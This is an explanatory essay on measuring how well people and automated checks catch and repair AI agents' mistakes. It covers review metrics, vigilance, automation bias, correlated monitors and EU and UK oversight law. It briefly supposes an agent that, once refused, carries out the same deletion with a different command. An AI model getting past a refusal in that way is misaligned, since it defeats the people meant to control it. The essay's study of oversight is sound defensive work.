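# Measuring whether people and systems can correct an AI agent's mistakes

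## How an agent's mistake gets corrected, or does not

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model receives a goal in ordinary words and produces a command. Software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, and so on until the task ends. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research and industry practice, divides this work into perception, planning, memory and execution. A plain chatbot lacks execution and leaves it to a person to act on its answers. An agent's wrong command may change a file, an account or a record before anyone has read it.

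Correction capacity is the share of an agent's mistakes, weighted by harm, that people and automated checks prevent from taking effect or repair afterwards. Appointing a reviewer (a person or an automated check that examines the agent's work) does not determine how large that share is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who get plenty of advice to double-check but very little help doing it.

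In a hypothetical case, a small online shop keeps 50,000 customer accounts in a database. Its developers have added about 200 fake accounts for testing, and one developer asks a coding agent to clean up the test data before a release. The agent inspects a few test accounts, finds that none has any orders, and writes a command to delete every account without an order. The command matches 9,200 accounts, about 9,000 of which belong to real people who registered, and perhaps saved an address, but have not bought anything yet.

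If the command runs, the accounts stay deleted, and whatever the agent does next starts from a database without them. The deletion also spreads, because each night another program copies changes from the database to the mailing list and the help desk. By morning the same 9,000 people are missing from those too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns of a similar effect when several agents work together and one agent's error compounds through the others. After seven days nobody can reverse the deletion, because the shop keeps its backups no longer than that. The command is valid, so the database returns no error message, and the shop's automated tests still pass because they cover only ordering and payment. A mistake like this, which produces no error message or failed test, is a silent defect.

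### The four steps of correction

To save the customer records, someone has to notice the command, judge it wrong, act in time, and repair any damage already done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effects. For a single mistake by an agent, it helps to merge assessing and deciding into one step, judging, and to treat repair as a separate step, because the agent's changes remain after someone intervenes.

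Whether a reviewer notices a mistake depends first on what information reaches them. If the agent's window shows only "cleaning up test data", the developer has no sign of a mistake to notice. If the window shows the full command as line 140 of a scrolling record, the information is there but easy to overlook. Gaube and colleagues treat availability and detection as separate conditions. The distinction matters in practice because showing more information improves availability but can make detection harder.

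Reviewers need to know the shop to judge whether an agent's action is a mistake. "Delete accounts without orders" looks reasonable to a contractor who started last week, but it would alarm anyone who knows that people often register before they buy. Showing how many accounts match would help both of them. If 9,200 match and the team remembers making about 200, that strongly suggests the deletion is too broad.

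To act in time, a person needs a working way to intervene and the authority, skill and willingness to use it. Suppose the deletion runs in batches and takes a minute. A developer who understands the problem after thirty seconds can save about half of the accounts if the stop button works and they won't get in trouble for delaying the release.

Repair begins with last night's backup, but restoring the whole database would erase every order placed since then. Someone has to extract and restore just the 9,000 accounts, and add the same people back to the mailing list and the help desk. Repair can also start after the first three steps have failed completely, when a customer who cannot log in writes to the help desk and the shop learns of the deletion. How much the shop can recover then depends on whether the complaint arrives on day two or day eight.

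### Where correction can happen

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a list of ways people can oversee an AI system, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg presented at a 2025 seminar. They can approve an output, monitor the system with the power to intervene, correct results, press a stop button, or examine an output after someone contests it. Agents work in many steps and leave changes behind, so the list should also include approving a plan before work starts and undoing the work afterwards.

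Approving the plan takes the least effort. In the shop's case, the plan might read "find test accounts, delete them, run the tests", and a careful developer would approve it, because the agent makes its mistake later, when it identifies the test accounts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the plan stated the rule for choosing accounts, the reviewer could object to that rule.

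An approval prompt is a message in which an agent asks a person for permission before it takes one action. Here, it would show the developer the actual deletion command. But an agent may need hundreds of commands for one task, most of them harmless, and a person who must approve every one will soon read few of them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Someone must still decide beforehand which actions those are, and a command labelled as test-data cleanup may not look like one of them.

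A person can watch the agent work and interrupt it instead of approving its actions. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, let the user redirect the work midway without abandoning it. Watching works better for slow mistakes, such as spending twenty minutes rewriting the wrong module, than for a one-minute deletion, which leaves little time to interrupt.

Automated checks are fast enough to stop the deletion. The shop could block any command that matches more than 500 accounts, so the developer would have to review this one, but the same rule would allow a command that deleted 300 real customers' accounts. A second AI model could check each command for subtler faults, but it might also mistake accounts without orders for test accounts. Adding reviewers helps much less unless they are independent, meaning that they don't tend to fail on the same cases as the agent or each other.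 For related reasons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute wants monitoring to run separately from the agent and not to rely on the agent's own reports.

Review afterwards can cover every action or only a sample. It comes too late to prevent the deletion, but it can start the repair and reveal patterns that no single action shows. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system or how people use it so that the same harm does not recur. In the shop, systemic oversight might mean labelling test accounts from then on.

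Stopping and undoing are the last resorts, and people easily confuse them. Stopping the deletion halfway still leaves 4,600 accounts missing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute asks for stop mechanisms beyond the agent's reach and describes a graded scheme from IBM that first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down for good. It also cites a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse each group as a unit. This could restore database rows, but it could not recall an e-mail telling 9,000 customers that the shop had closed their accounts.

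### The four outcomes of a review

Review at any point has four possible outcomes, because the action is either a mistake or acceptable, and the reviewer either stops (or flags) it or lets it through.

| | The action is a mistake | The action is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer stops or flags it** | Mistake caught: the developer refuses to delete the 9,200 accounts | False alarm: the developer refuses to delete the 200 real test accounts |
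| **Reviewer lets it through** | Mistake missed: the developer approves, and 9,000 customers lose their accounts | Correct pass: the developer approves the deletion of the 200 test accounts |

The catch rate is the share of mistaken actions that a reviewer stops or flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer stops or flags. The override rate is the share of all the agent's actions or recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes, whether rightly or wrongly.

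Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are mistakes. One reviewer rejects 12 actions, 8 of them mistaken and 4 acceptable, for a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. A second reviewer also rejects 12, but only 1 is a mistake, for a catch rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Both reviewers have an override rate of 12%, which can be computed just by counting rejections. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate also require finding out which actions were mistakes, and that is most of the work in measuring correction.

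The catch rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can distinguish between mistakes and acceptable actions from how much evidence the observer wants before flagging a mistake. A stricter reviewer catches more mistakes but also interrupts more good work. Catching more mistakes while interrupting less good work requires better information or greater ability.

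### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The classic account of this difficulty is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators in automated industrial plants. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice just when the process becomes abnormal. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get it.

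Bainbridge's sharpest point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot confirm in real time that each decision is right. She called such checking "an impossible task". How far this applies to agents depends on what the reviewer knows. The developer at the shop only needs to remember that people register before they buy, and doesn't need to write database commands better than the agent does. Her argument applies fully when the reviewer has no such knowledge of their own.

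People's attention can lapse even when they have the skill to do a task. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, trained and motivated radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth's first experiments in 1948, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Over one to two hours, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just above 50% in the other two. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

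Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may lose some of their ability to tell signals from noise, become more reluctant to report what they see, or look away and think about something else. The review describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how often a target appeared, from 2% to 36% of displays. When targets were rare, observers reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. So as an agent improves and its mistakes become rarer, a person may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The size of the effect may well differ for someone reading commands, because the laboratory tasks involved slightly enlarged disks and jumping clock hands.

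Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six recommendations that contradicted the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although Skitka had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but they did worse when the aid failed,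 which is when a reviewer is needed.

Expertise partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the results show how much a wrong suggestion can reduce accuracy but are little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

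The conditions in which people use agents make all of this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and people often start an agent so that they can do something else. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Requiring a response each time does not guarantee that they pay attention. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The developer at the shop can likewise click "approve" on the deletion without noticing what it is.

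## Calculating correction capacity

To calculate correction capacity, let s be the share of mistakes that people and automated checks stop before they take effect. Of the mistakes that get through, let d be the share that someone notices while repair is still possible, and of those, let r be the share that someone repairs successfully. Correction capacity is then

s + (1 − s) × d × r

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, with s = 0.3, d = 0.5 and r = 0.6. Reviewers stop 30 mistakes, and the other 70 take effect. Someone notices 35 of those 70 in time, and 21 of the 35 repairs work. Reviewers and repairers together correct 51 of the 100 mistakes, so the correction capacity is 0.51.

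The formula also helps in deciding what to improve. In this example, raising s by 0.1 lifts capacity to 0.58, while the same increase in d or r lifts it only to about 0.55, because a mistake that isn't stopped early must be both noticed and repaired, and many still fail at one of those steps. Where undoing is easy, as with edits to a document that keeps every old version, d × r can be close to 1, and stopping mistakes early adds little. An e-mail to 9,000 customers can hardly be undone, so r is close to zero and capacity depends almost entirely on s.

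Because d and r are multiplied, noticing errors adds nothing to correction capacity unless some of them are repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A count of flags would suggest that these systems noticed almost a third of their errors, but d × r was zero. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any that a repair rescued, and r may well be higher for agents in general.

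*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-aid payments, also keeps detection and correction separate. It starts with an AI that flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers who fix 80% of the real errors flagged. Lowering either figure to 60% left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the error target by reviewing only what the AI flagged. Even flagging every detectable error did not reduce the types of error that the AI could not detect.

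### Weighting by harm

Simply counting mistakes gives a misspelt comment the same weight as 9,000 deleted accounts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and correction capacity needs the same weighting. For each mistake, someone estimates the loss it would cause if nobody corrected it. Correction capacity is the loss averted divided by the total estimated loss.

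Suppose 98 of an agent's 100 mistakes would cost $10 each and the other two would cost $10,000 each, for a total of $20,980. A check that stops 60 of the small mistakes has a capacity of 60% by count but 3% by harm, while a check that stops just the two large ones has a capacity of 2% by count and 95% by harm. The formula also works if s, d and r are shares of harm instead of shares of mistakes, and r can then reflect partial repair. For example, if the online shop restores its deleted accounts on the second day, it repairs only part of the harm, because customers have already spent a day or more unable to log in.

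Weighting by harm makes the result less stable. If the second check had missed one of the two large mistakes, its capacity would have fallen from 95% to 48%. A harm-weighted figure from a short period may therefore depend on one or two mistakes and on someone's estimate of the harm they would have caused.

Interventions can also do harm. Rejecting an acceptable action delays work, and a clumsy repair can cost more than the mistake, as it would if the shop restored its whole database and erased a day's orders. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The net figure subtracts this harm:

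net capacity = (harm averted − harm from wrong interventions) ÷ harm the mistakes would have done uncorrected

Suppose the check that stops 60 small mistakes also blocks 200 acceptable actions, and each blocked action costs the shop $5. The check then averts $600 of harm and causes $1,000. Its net capacity is about −2%, so the shop would be better off without it.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory gives a number both to a reviewer's ability to tell mistakes from acceptable actions and to the evidence the reviewer demands before rejecting one. It assumes that every action arouses some amount of suspicion. Acceptable actions mostly arouse little and mistakes arouse more, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever falls above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and unrelated to the d above, is the distance between the centres of the two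 curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of mistakes and rejects 16% of acceptable actions has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who rejects 60% of mistakes and 60% of acceptable actions has a d′ of zero, because the rejections don't help identify which actions are mistakes. The usual measure of the threshold is minus half the sum of the two z values. A higher value means the reviewer requires more evidence before rejecting an action.

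*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. It argues that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and it sorts the influences on detection into features of the task, the system and the person. Any of these may change overseers' sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs, or their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. The paper extends the approach to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which outputs are errors. The same problem arises with agents whenever people disagree about whether an action was a mistake.

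Showing reviewers how many accounts a command will delete may raise their sensitivity, while threatening to blame them for missed mistakes may only make them reject more of everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, points out that either effect can change accuracy, so an accuracy score cannot show which one occurred. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because these figures can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require.

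Override rates can even rank two reviewers the wrong way round. Suppose both examine the same 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions rejected | 300 | 20 |
| Harmful actions caught | 3 | 16 |
| Acceptable actions rejected | 297 | 4 |
| Override rate | 3% | 0.2% |
| Catch rate | 15% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 0.04% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 4.2 |

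A manager who saw rejections as a sign of diligence would rate A fifteen times as highly as B, although B catches more than five times as many harmful actions. When mistakes are this rare, almost all overrides are false alarms unless the reviewer is very good.

The two reviewers' thresholds are fairly close, at about 1.5 for A and 1.3 for B, so most of the difference between them is in sensitivity. If A were told to be stricter and its sensitivity stayed the same, it would have to reject about half of the acceptable actions, or nearly 5,000, to catch 16 harmful ones.

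With so few mistakes, a reviewer may well catch all of them or none, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number caught and one to the number of mistakes. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%.

The same work gives a rule for the best threshold. The reviewer should reject an action when the evidence is more than β times as likely to appear with a mistake as with an acceptable action. β is the ratio of acceptable actions to mistakes, multiplied by what is at stake in judging an acceptable action correctly and divided by what is at stake in judging a mistake correctly. In the example there are 499 acceptable actions for every harmful one. If a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the reviewer should reject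 whenever the evidence points even slightly towards a mistake. If harmful actions become ten times rarer and a miss is still 499 times as bad, β rises to about 10.

When mistakes become rarer, a sensible reviewer will miss a larger share of them, as Baddeley and Colquhoun's observers did when targets were rare. A falling catch rate is therefore not by itself evidence that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

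### When review pays

Reviewing an action brings a benefit only if the action is a mistake and the reviewer catches it. If p is the probability of a mistake, H the catch rate and L the loss avoided by each catch, the average benefit per review is pHL. Against this, the reviewer wrongly stops an acceptable action with probability (1 − p)F, where F is the false-alarm rate, and each false alarm costs c. Every review also costs k in time and money, whatever the outcome. Review pays when

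pHL > (1 − p)Fc + k

Suppose that in the two-reviewer example each harmful action would cost $1,000, each false alarm causes $10 of delay and each review costs $1. Reviewer B prevents $16,000 of losses, causes $40 of delay and costs $10,000 in reviews, for a net gain of $5,960. Reviewer A prevents $3,000 of losses, causes $2,970 of delay and costs the same $10,000, for a net loss of $9,970.

B also becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If only 2 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, B would avert about $1,600 in damage and still cost $10,000. The expected benefit shrinks in proportion to p, but the cost of reviewing each action stays the same. With these figures, B breaks even at about 13 harmful actions per 10,000. Below that, the shop would do better to make each review cheaper or to send B only the actions most likely to go wrong or do great damage.

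*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a similar condition for the fields that software reads from a financial document. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $1, review must lower the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. Using a single confidence cut-off for all fields is therefore generally wrong, because an error in one field may cost far more than an error in another.

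The rarity of errors can also change which reviewer is the better choice. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents at reviewing financial memos. With most of the models tested, the teams caught more defects but raised more false alarms. At the defect rate in the test memos, the team was the better choice if the harm from a miss, divided by the harm from a false alarm, reached a threshold somewhere between 0.4 and 1.3. With defects in only 1% to 5% of places, that threshold was roughly 10 to 60 times higher. A test with many planted errors can therefore favour a suspicious reviewer who would be a poor choice in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

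The condition so far treats the catch rate as fixed, but people can catch more by checking for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. In its example, a defect, if there is one, takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, while missing it loses 600 minutes later. Finding it therefore saves 590 minutes, so it is worth checking for another minute while the chance that a defect remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

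A well-informed checker therefore lets through defects at a rate of 0.85% whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 1%. With the better AI, checking takes about eleven and a half minutes less per draft, and the catch rate falls from about 92% to 15%. Because correction capacity is a ratio, it can fall sharply while the number of uncorrected mistakes stays the same. Anyone comparing two agents also needs to know how much harm remains after correction.

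Lijo's model depends on the checker knowing the error rate. He tested this by having an AI reviewer check drafts written by another AI. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing instead of adjusting gradually as the model predicts. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Checking can stop if the error rate is below 0.85%, but being 95% confident of that takes 352 checked drafts in a row without a defect.

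### The rising cost of motivating reviewers

Even when review benefits the organisation, the reviewer may have little reason to make an effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the school's professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI makes fewer errors, the pay needed to keep people checking it carefully rises sharply. A company may then rationally delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

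A reviewer who is paid a bonus for each correct result can approve everything and still earn the bonus whenever the AI is right. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so the reward for effort is the bonus multiplied by the error rate. If errors fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the bonus must be ten times as large to justify the same effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment that is linear in accuracy, the expected cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complex payment rules based only on accuracy can slow this growth, but the required payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

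Yin and colleagues propose having the AI give a deliberately wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting it. The reward for effort then depends on how often the organisation plants errors, which it controls, rather than on how often the AI fails. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary tasks, a difficulty that Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

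These results are theorems about reviewers who weigh pay against effort and know the AI's error rate. A nurse or an engineer may check carefully for reasons other than pay. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but the theorems cannot establish this because it is one of their assumptions. The argument probably applies best to people who review large volumes of routine work for pay.

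### What a second check is worth

Adding an automated check may cost less than paying for more human attention, but its value depends on how independent it is of the existing checks. If two independent checks each miss 20% of mistakes, the second misses 20% of those the first let through, so together they miss 4%.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) measures departures from independence by the correlation between two checks' failures. This is zero if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they always fail together. For two checks with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ, the share of mistakes that both miss is

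m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second check lowers the share of missed mistakes by 8 percentage points instead of 16. When the two miss rates are equal, a correlation of 0.5 removes half the benefit of the second check, and a correlation of 1 removes all of it.

Multiplying two checks' miss rates can greatly underestimate how many mistakes get past both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports results for 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A check's own miss rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much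 it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

### Review burden

Organisations often begin with the result they need and then find out how much human checking it takes. Review burden is the share of the work that people must check to reach a set level of reliability. If people check only part of the work, then

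reliability = share accepted unchecked × accuracy of that share + share reviewed × success rate of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI use this equation in *READY or Not* (2026). They gave 16 AI systems 750 clinical-audit cases, such as deciding from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the lower 95% confidence bound had to reach the target.

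Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. By the equation above, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Wharton's summary likewise recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people can focus their checking where the AI is likely to fail.

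Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target. Coarse confidence levels can distort comparisons between models. Qwen 3.7 Plus's confidence was a better guide than MiniMax M3's, but Qwen needed 61.9% of cases reviewed and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Coarse levels don't explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 reached a higher estimated reliability with less review.

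Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of reviewed cases correctly, for every system and at every threshold, but did not measure this. Clinicians' accuracy could be lower in practice, because the cases sent to review are likely to be harder than average and a clinician who sees the AI's wrong answer may accept it. The researchers therefore also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Under the 90% assumption, no threshold in the study could raise reliability above 90%.

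Reviewers may also do worse as their load grows, which would lower correction capacity. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 actions and then tires. Sending this reviewer 72% of a set of 125 actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, and sending all of them let 39% through. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative.

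If a system doesn't state its confidence, people have no basis for choosing which output to leave unchecked. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services and allowed errors to remain in 1% of the output. Without stated confidence, people had to review everything. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share people had to review fell to 49%, but three of the 20 combinations of model and task exceeded the permitted error rate. Someone who already knew where the errors were could have set the confidence threshold for skipping review so that people reviewed only 40%, so a threshold needs to be tested on new cases.

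### What can be observed and what needs known errors

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that oversight evaluations measure detection, intervention quality, time, mental workload and recovery, not just whether an approval step exists. Ordinary records provide only some of the data needed for these measurements.

| Quantity | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|
| Override rate, share of work reviewed, time per review | Records of ordinary use |
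| False-alarm rate (F) | An examination of the rejected actions and an estimate of how many actions were acceptable |
| Share of repairs that work (r) | A comparison of the repaired files or records with their correct state |
| Error rate (p) | A thorough examination of a random sample of all actions |
| Catch rate (H), share stopped (s), share noticed in time (d), sensitivity (d′) | A set of known errors, including missed ones |
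| Correlation between checks | The results of both checks on the same known errors |
| Loss from a mistake (L) and harm weights | Past incidents and judgement |

The false-alarm rate is the easiest of these to obtain after the records themselves. When mistakes are rare, almost all actions are acceptable, so dividing the number of wrong rejections by the total number of actions estimates the rate accurately enough. To count reviewer A's wrong rejections, someone would need to examine only the 300 rejected actions.

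Finding A's catch rate is much harder, because the 17 missed harmful actions are among 9,700 that A approved. Someone who examined 100 of those at random would most likely find none. Planting errors avoids this search, because the tester knows how many there are and where. But it does not show how often the agent makes mistakes in its ordinary work, because the tester decides how many errors to plant. An organisation that wants to know whether review is worthwhile must therefore also examine a sample of that ordinary work.

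## What separates a safeguard from a symbolic review step

A symbolic review step takes place and leaves a record but does not change outcomes. Testing it with known errors would expose it, because reviewers would catch almost none of them. Most rules that call for human review describe what a reviewer should have, such as authority, information and training, but do not require a test of whether the reviewer catches errors.

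### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation, including that action), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). A reviewer is effective, on their definition, if and only if all four conditions hold. Any of them could fail when the online shop's developer has to approve the command that deletes 9,200 accounts.

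The developer has causal power if the software waits for an answer and a refusal prevents the deletion. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores objections by default. A "cancel" button would be a pseudo-option if it closed the agent's window while the database kept deleting, and so would a refusal if the agent then deleted the same accounts with a different command. Delaying a release on its due date is unattractive but still a real option.

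Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. A developer who cannot read database commands would still have enough reason to refuse if they saw the number of matching accounts, but they also need to know what refusing will do.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow it through, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving cars as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A developer facing the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may lack self-control in this sense without being careless by nature, and fewer prompts would probably help.

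The developer no longer has the right intentions for the role if they care more about releasing on time than about the accounts. Making reviewers answer for their decisions may make them more careful, but if only refusals require a written report, some will approve what they would otherwise have refused. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but can make good intentions more likely by making the job motivating and satisfying.

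According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, a developer who lacked any of the three is not to blame for the lost accounts, even if their approval is on record.

The four conditions are better for identifying a weak review step than for certifying a strong one. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because different settings require different amounts of power and knowledge. Two reviewers could therefore seem to meet all four conditions even if one catches 80% of mistakes and the other 30%.

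### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" for as long as they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education, so the rule probably doesn't cover the shop's coding agent.

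The duty does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

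Article 14 defines the aim of oversight as a result, preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the measures it lists are arrangements that must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing about intentions in this list, though it includes their other three conditions. They also point out that it covers the system's outputs but not its inputs. In the shop, the inputs would have revealed that the agent based its rule on the few test accounts it had inspected.

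*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor would ask whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to overtrust AI. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time to test whether they detect its errors and correctly override them. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass. Experimental results may not carry over to another workplace, and the experiments are expensive and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass.

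DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard, has clauses on reaction time, overloaded reviewers and testing for automation bias. Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If the final version keeps the testing clause, companies that follow the standard would need at least some evidence of how their overseers perform.

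Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such decisions under exceptions such as explicit consent, but they must then generally let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes European guidance that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

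These restrictions don't apply to decisions with real human involvement, which gives organisations a reason to include a person in the process even if that person does nothing. Regulators therefore have to decide when involvement is real. In the UK, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime based on safeguards.

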